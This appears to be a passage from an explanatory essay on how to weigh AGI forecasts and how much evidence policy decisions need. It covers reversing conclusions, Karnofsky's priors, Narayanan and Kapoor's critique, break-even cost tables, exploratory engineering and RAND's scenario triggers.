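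An even easier method is **reversing the conclusion**, which means asking whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. People usually praise studies that agree with them and find fault with those that don't. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but telling them to consider the opposite result largely removed the bias.

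Anyone following AI can use the ARC-AGI-3 scores to check their own reasoning for wishful thinking. A sceptic who took the near-zero score of March 2026 as evidence that AGI was far off should ask whether she has any reason to dismiss September's much higher score besides disliking its implications. An enthusiast who celebrated the September score should ask whether she had blamed the March score on the test.

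## How much evidence a forecast needs

After checking her reasoning for wishful thinking, a forecaster still has to decide whether her evidence is good enough, which depends on how she will use the forecast. A driver wears a seat belt without believing she will crash, because fastening it takes two seconds and a crash could kill her. But if a stranger told her to sell her car because she would crash on Tuesday, she would want to know his evidence first.

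Arguments about the "burden of proof" for AGI often confuse believing a forecast with acting on it.

### Turning "too wild" into a number

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) is mainly about what to believe. He estimated that AI able to automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology had a more than 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the "most important century", in which such AI determines who or what runs the world, perhaps for billions of years.

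Many people find this too wild to take seriously, as Karnofsky himself did at first. He treats this reaction as an unstated prior. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener can doubt her without finding a flaw in the business plan, because almost no startups become that successful. The founder can respond by explaining what makes hers different. Once we put a number on the prior, we can work out how strong her explanation has to be.

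The table does this for two of Karnofsky's priors. The last column is a new calculation from his figures.

| Prior | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, all centuries equal | 1 in 100,000 | 15–30% | 18,000 to 43,000 |
| Most important century, allowing for how early we live | 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | 180 to 430 |
| Time spent trying, by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
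| Time spent trying, by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 |
| Time spent trying, by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The first row assumes that humans have existed for 50,000 centuries and will last another 50,000. Karnofsky replies that if civilisation could last billions of years, we live near its beginning, when the big turning points are more likely. If there is a 10 percent chance that people launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has a 1 in 1,000 chance. He accepts that this still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold, which he tries to narrow with signs that our time is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. A forecaster who only wants to know when AGI will arrive can ignore both rows, since AGI could arrive in a century that isn't the most important.

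The other rows use Davidson's central estimates, which Karnofsky calls "not much lower" than his own. That description is fair for 2036, but for the later dates he needs evidence that is seven or eight times as likely if his forecast is right as if it is wrong. He looks for it in surveys of AI researchers and in Cotra's biological anchors.

Karnofsky also considers the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. A historical review he cites found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow programs for businesses. One period of excessive optimism fifty years ago is a weaker reason to discount today's forecasts than constant hype would be. Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, produced this review and most of the other reports he relies on.

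### The growth prior

Karnofsky's reply is weakest on economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, while the AI he describes could make it grow by 100 percent a year or more. The sceptic says the world doesn't change that fast, and Karnofsky admits this makes him doubt dates of 2036 and earlier.

Karnofsky answers that growth has sped up throughout history, and that a model which extends this acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. In the simplest such model, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. An economy growing at 2 percent would then double in 25 years, double again in the next 12 and a half, and become infinitely large after 50. But growth has been fairly steady for the past two centuries, so this pattern fails in the period with the best records. The model he cites is more flexible, but its author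 warned that it couldn't fully account for the industrial revolution and that people should read its projection loosely. Karnofsky suggests that the steady period may be a "blip". A sceptic could just as well say that farming and industry each raised growth once, and that nothing guarantees a third rise.

The sceptic's argument that growth would already be picking up if such AI were near also has limits. Suppose the chance of growth already picking up is 30 percent if the AI is ten years away and 2 percent if it isn't. Steady growth then has a likelihood ratio of 0.71, which lowers a 10 percent forecast to about 7 percent. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures, as Sarma and colleagues note, so even 30 percent may be too high.

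### Waiting for the experts

A sceptic who doesn't trust herself to weigh any of this may prefer to wait until hundreds of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, agrees that the people discussing these forecasts are too few and too alike, but gives three reasons against waiting:

- The consensus may come too late. If greenhouse emissions had only started rising recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to form before cutting them.
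- Critics are more likely to look for flaws in a claim that people take seriously.
- A rule of ignoring every claim without a consensus behind it guarantees that whoever follows it will never be early to an important problem.

The second reason supports publishing the claim and paying critics to attack it, but little more. The third is true, but the same rule also protects people from many false alarms. Whether the rule is good depends on how often it errs in each direction and how much harm each kind of error does, which moves the argument from what to believe to what to do.

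### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who wants a government to act on a probability must first justify it. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on that number without asking for evidence. The paper is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but most of its argument also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

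A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as an insurer counts car accidents, or by calculating from a trusted model. Astronomers do some of both for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no close precedents and no tested theory.

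That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the experts still put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1 percent.

A good record on other questions isn't enough to show whose forecast to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a probability below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier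 score.

They also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a betting site, which doesn't have to explain its odds, an official who bans a company from releasing a model owes an explanation. So the people calling for the ban carry the burden of proof, which includes showing that their estimates aren't too high.

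In a later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they treat this burden as a matter of degree. A policy needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A licensing regime imposed by emergency decree would meet all three conditions, while paying hospitals to improve their computer security would meet at most the first.

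The argument about track records is weaker against forecasts of AGI, because they rarely involve tiny probabilities. If events of some kind happen 25 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 25 percent will very probably outscore one who says 50 percent after a few dozen independent questions. Those questions would have to be about nearer milestones, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to AGI. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept milestone forecasts for policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, partly because forecasters can build a track record on them.

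### When preparing pays

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate, because whatever it then does will suit some probabilities and not others. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives by 2036, C the cost of preparing, and B the loss that preparing would prevent if AGI does arrive. Preparing pays on average if:

p × B > C

The break-even probability is therefore C / B. The table applies this to a government choosing among three policies. All the amounts are invented.

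| Policy | Cost | Loss prevented if AGI arrives by 2036 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff and build a laboratory to test AI systems | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| Expand retraining and unemployment insurance in advance | $20 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| Stop all large training runs for a year | $60 billion | $100 billion | 60% |

Davidson's formula gave a 2.6 percent probability of AGI by the end of 2036, and the mix of analogies gave between 25 and 41 percent. At any of these probabilities, the laboratory is worth funding and the halt is not justified, so the government needs to debate the forecast only when deciding on the middle policy. If better oversight of existing AI would recover half the laboratory's cost, the laboratory's break-even probability falls to 1 percent.

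A government that declines to forecast and builds no laboratory acts as it would if it put the chance of AGI below 2 percent, but it doesn't have to defend that estimate.

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor do propose an alternative that includes "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Examples are technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, compulsory accident reporting and whistleblower protection. The laboratory fits that list. The two sides can therefore agree on that cheap policy without agreeing on a probability, and their dispute is mainly about expensive or restrictive policies.

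Their own position on those policies includes the forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that nobody can be confident about that either without a reliable way to estimate the risk.

### When the calculation fails

The formula breaks down when someone makes the loss large enough. Suppose she puts the loss from human extinction at $100 quadrillion because it would also prevent every future generation. A $1 trillion policy that would prevent extinction then breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100,000. If she multiplies the loss by a thousand, the policy breaks even at 1 in 100 million, and if she calls the loss infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

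Tiny probabilities can also justify the opposite policy. If a ban on powerful AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, someone else can suggest a two-in-a-million chance that it causes extinction, perhaps by leaving all such AI under the control of a few people who make the same mistake. The decision then depends on which of two invented numbers is larger. It is sensible to use the formula only when the evidence can show whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. Evidence about AGI may distinguish 2 percent from 60 percent, but no available evidence can distinguish 1 in 100 million from 1 in 10 billion.

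The formula also requires an estimate of what the policy would change, which most forecasts don't include. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and were sure that engineers would deflect it, they would forecast almost no chance of a collision. Cancelling the deflection because of that forecast would be a disaster. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which compare what happens with and without a given decision.

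### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, faced a related problem because he couldn't test machines that nobody yet had the tools to build. So in *Nanosystems* (1992) and later writings he set out a stricter way to argue about them, which he calls exploratory engineering. The engineer relies only on well-established physics. Where a quantity is uncertain, she assumes an unfavourable value and leaves a wide margin. She may choose a clumsy design because it is easier to analyse than a better one. She claims that a machine at least this capable is possible, but doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build it.

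Spaceflight shows how the margins work. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of rocket flight based on this equation:

mass left after the burn / mass at the start = e^(−gain in speed / exhaust speed)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs to add about 9.5 kilometres a second of speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, a single-stage rocket ends its burn with 9 percent of its starting mass. If the tanks and engines turn out to weigh 10 percent of the starting mass, the rocket can't reach orbit.

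An exploratory engineer would instead propose a stack of three rockets, each dropping away when it is empty. Each rocket supplies a third of the speed and ends its burn with 45 percent of the mass it started with. If its tanks and engines make up 20 percent of that starting mass, 25 percent is left for whatever it carries, and 1.6 percent of the whole stack's original mass reaches orbit as cargo. If they make up 30 percent, 0.3 percent still reaches orbit. The design is wasteful, but the claim that such a rocket can reach orbit holds even if the estimate of tank and engine mass is badly wrong. The claim does not include a date, and the first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper.

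Wide margins protect better against errors in the numbers than against effects the analysis left out. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's molecular machines couldn't work, because the "fingers" needed to place each atom would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The dispute is a reason to combine Drexler's method with experiments, as Szabo's "falsifiable design" requires.

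AGI meets this standard only in part. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, but an exploratory engineer wants a design whose performance she can calculate, and no equation gives a computer's general intelligence from its size and program. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^15 to 10^21 operations a second, so she could leave a margin by assuming 10^22, but that wouldn't help if she didn't know what program to run.

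Brain emulation comes closer, because it copies something that already works, but it depends on the untested assumption that the copy can leave out the finest detail. Even if that assumption holds, a forecaster can't get a date from it.

### RAND's scenarios and triggers

Officials who can't get a reliable date still have to plan. Sarma and colleagues propose that officials treat forecasts as scenarios, as defence planners do. Officials would prepare for several possible futures, favour measures that help in most of them, and decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider.

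The evidence needed before acting depends on the policy. Security measures should begin once an AI system demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if no company has released the system. Support for workers can begin after job losses and falling wages appear, but the government has to build the programmes beforehand because that takes years. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts.

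They give two examples of triggers that should lead planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far off: AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. The second trigger needs a better definition because the share depends on how the research is measured. Agents were already doing about 76 percent of OpenAI's research by its figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, but almost none if measured by who chooses the research questions.

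Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because people can't specify the right threshold years ahead. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional exams without any dramatic change in policy. This is a real difficulty, but a trigger that only calls for another discussion is easy to ignore. One compromise would be to fix in advance who must respond and by when, but leave the content of the response open. For example, a minister might have to publish a revised plan within 60 days.

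RAND reports that language models primarily drafted these proposals and that the researchers corrected invented citations and overstated claims. At least one mistake remains, because the review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on the misread spreadsheet column. A human author could easily have missed this too, and the advice about scenarios doesn't depend on it. But readers should check the review's factual claims against the original sources before relying on them.

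### Possible, nearer, and by a date

"AGI is coming" can mean that AGI is possible, that it is getting nearer, or that it will arrive by a certain year. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often support one with evidence for another.

One working example is enough to show that a goal is possible, as birds were for flight. A calculation with wide margins is also enough, but neither shows when the goal will be reached.

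A forecaster who claims that a goal is getting nearer needs observations that would be less likely if it were not. A rising test score qualifies only if the score would probably have stalled had developers learned nothing except how to pass the test. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates, as highly robust signals. They are rating how consistent and independent the signals are, and they don't claim that the signals predict any particular year.

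Forecasting a date requires much more evidence than showing that a goal is possible or that researchers are getting closer to it. The forecaster has to say what would count as reaching the goal, how much work remains, how fast people will do it and what might interrupt them. An error in any of these can move the date by decades, and Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as a sign of low robustness. Fusion researchers could show that their goal was possible and that they were getting closer, but they still missed most of their dates.

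An official who hears that AGI will arrive by 2032 should therefore ask how the forecaster defines AGI, what probability she gives the forecast, how accurate her shorter-term forecasts have been, and what observation would change her mind. Rough answers are enough for deciding whether to build the $2 billion laboratory. Before stopping every large training run for a year, the official should want answers that have held up under criticism from people who disagree with the forecaster.
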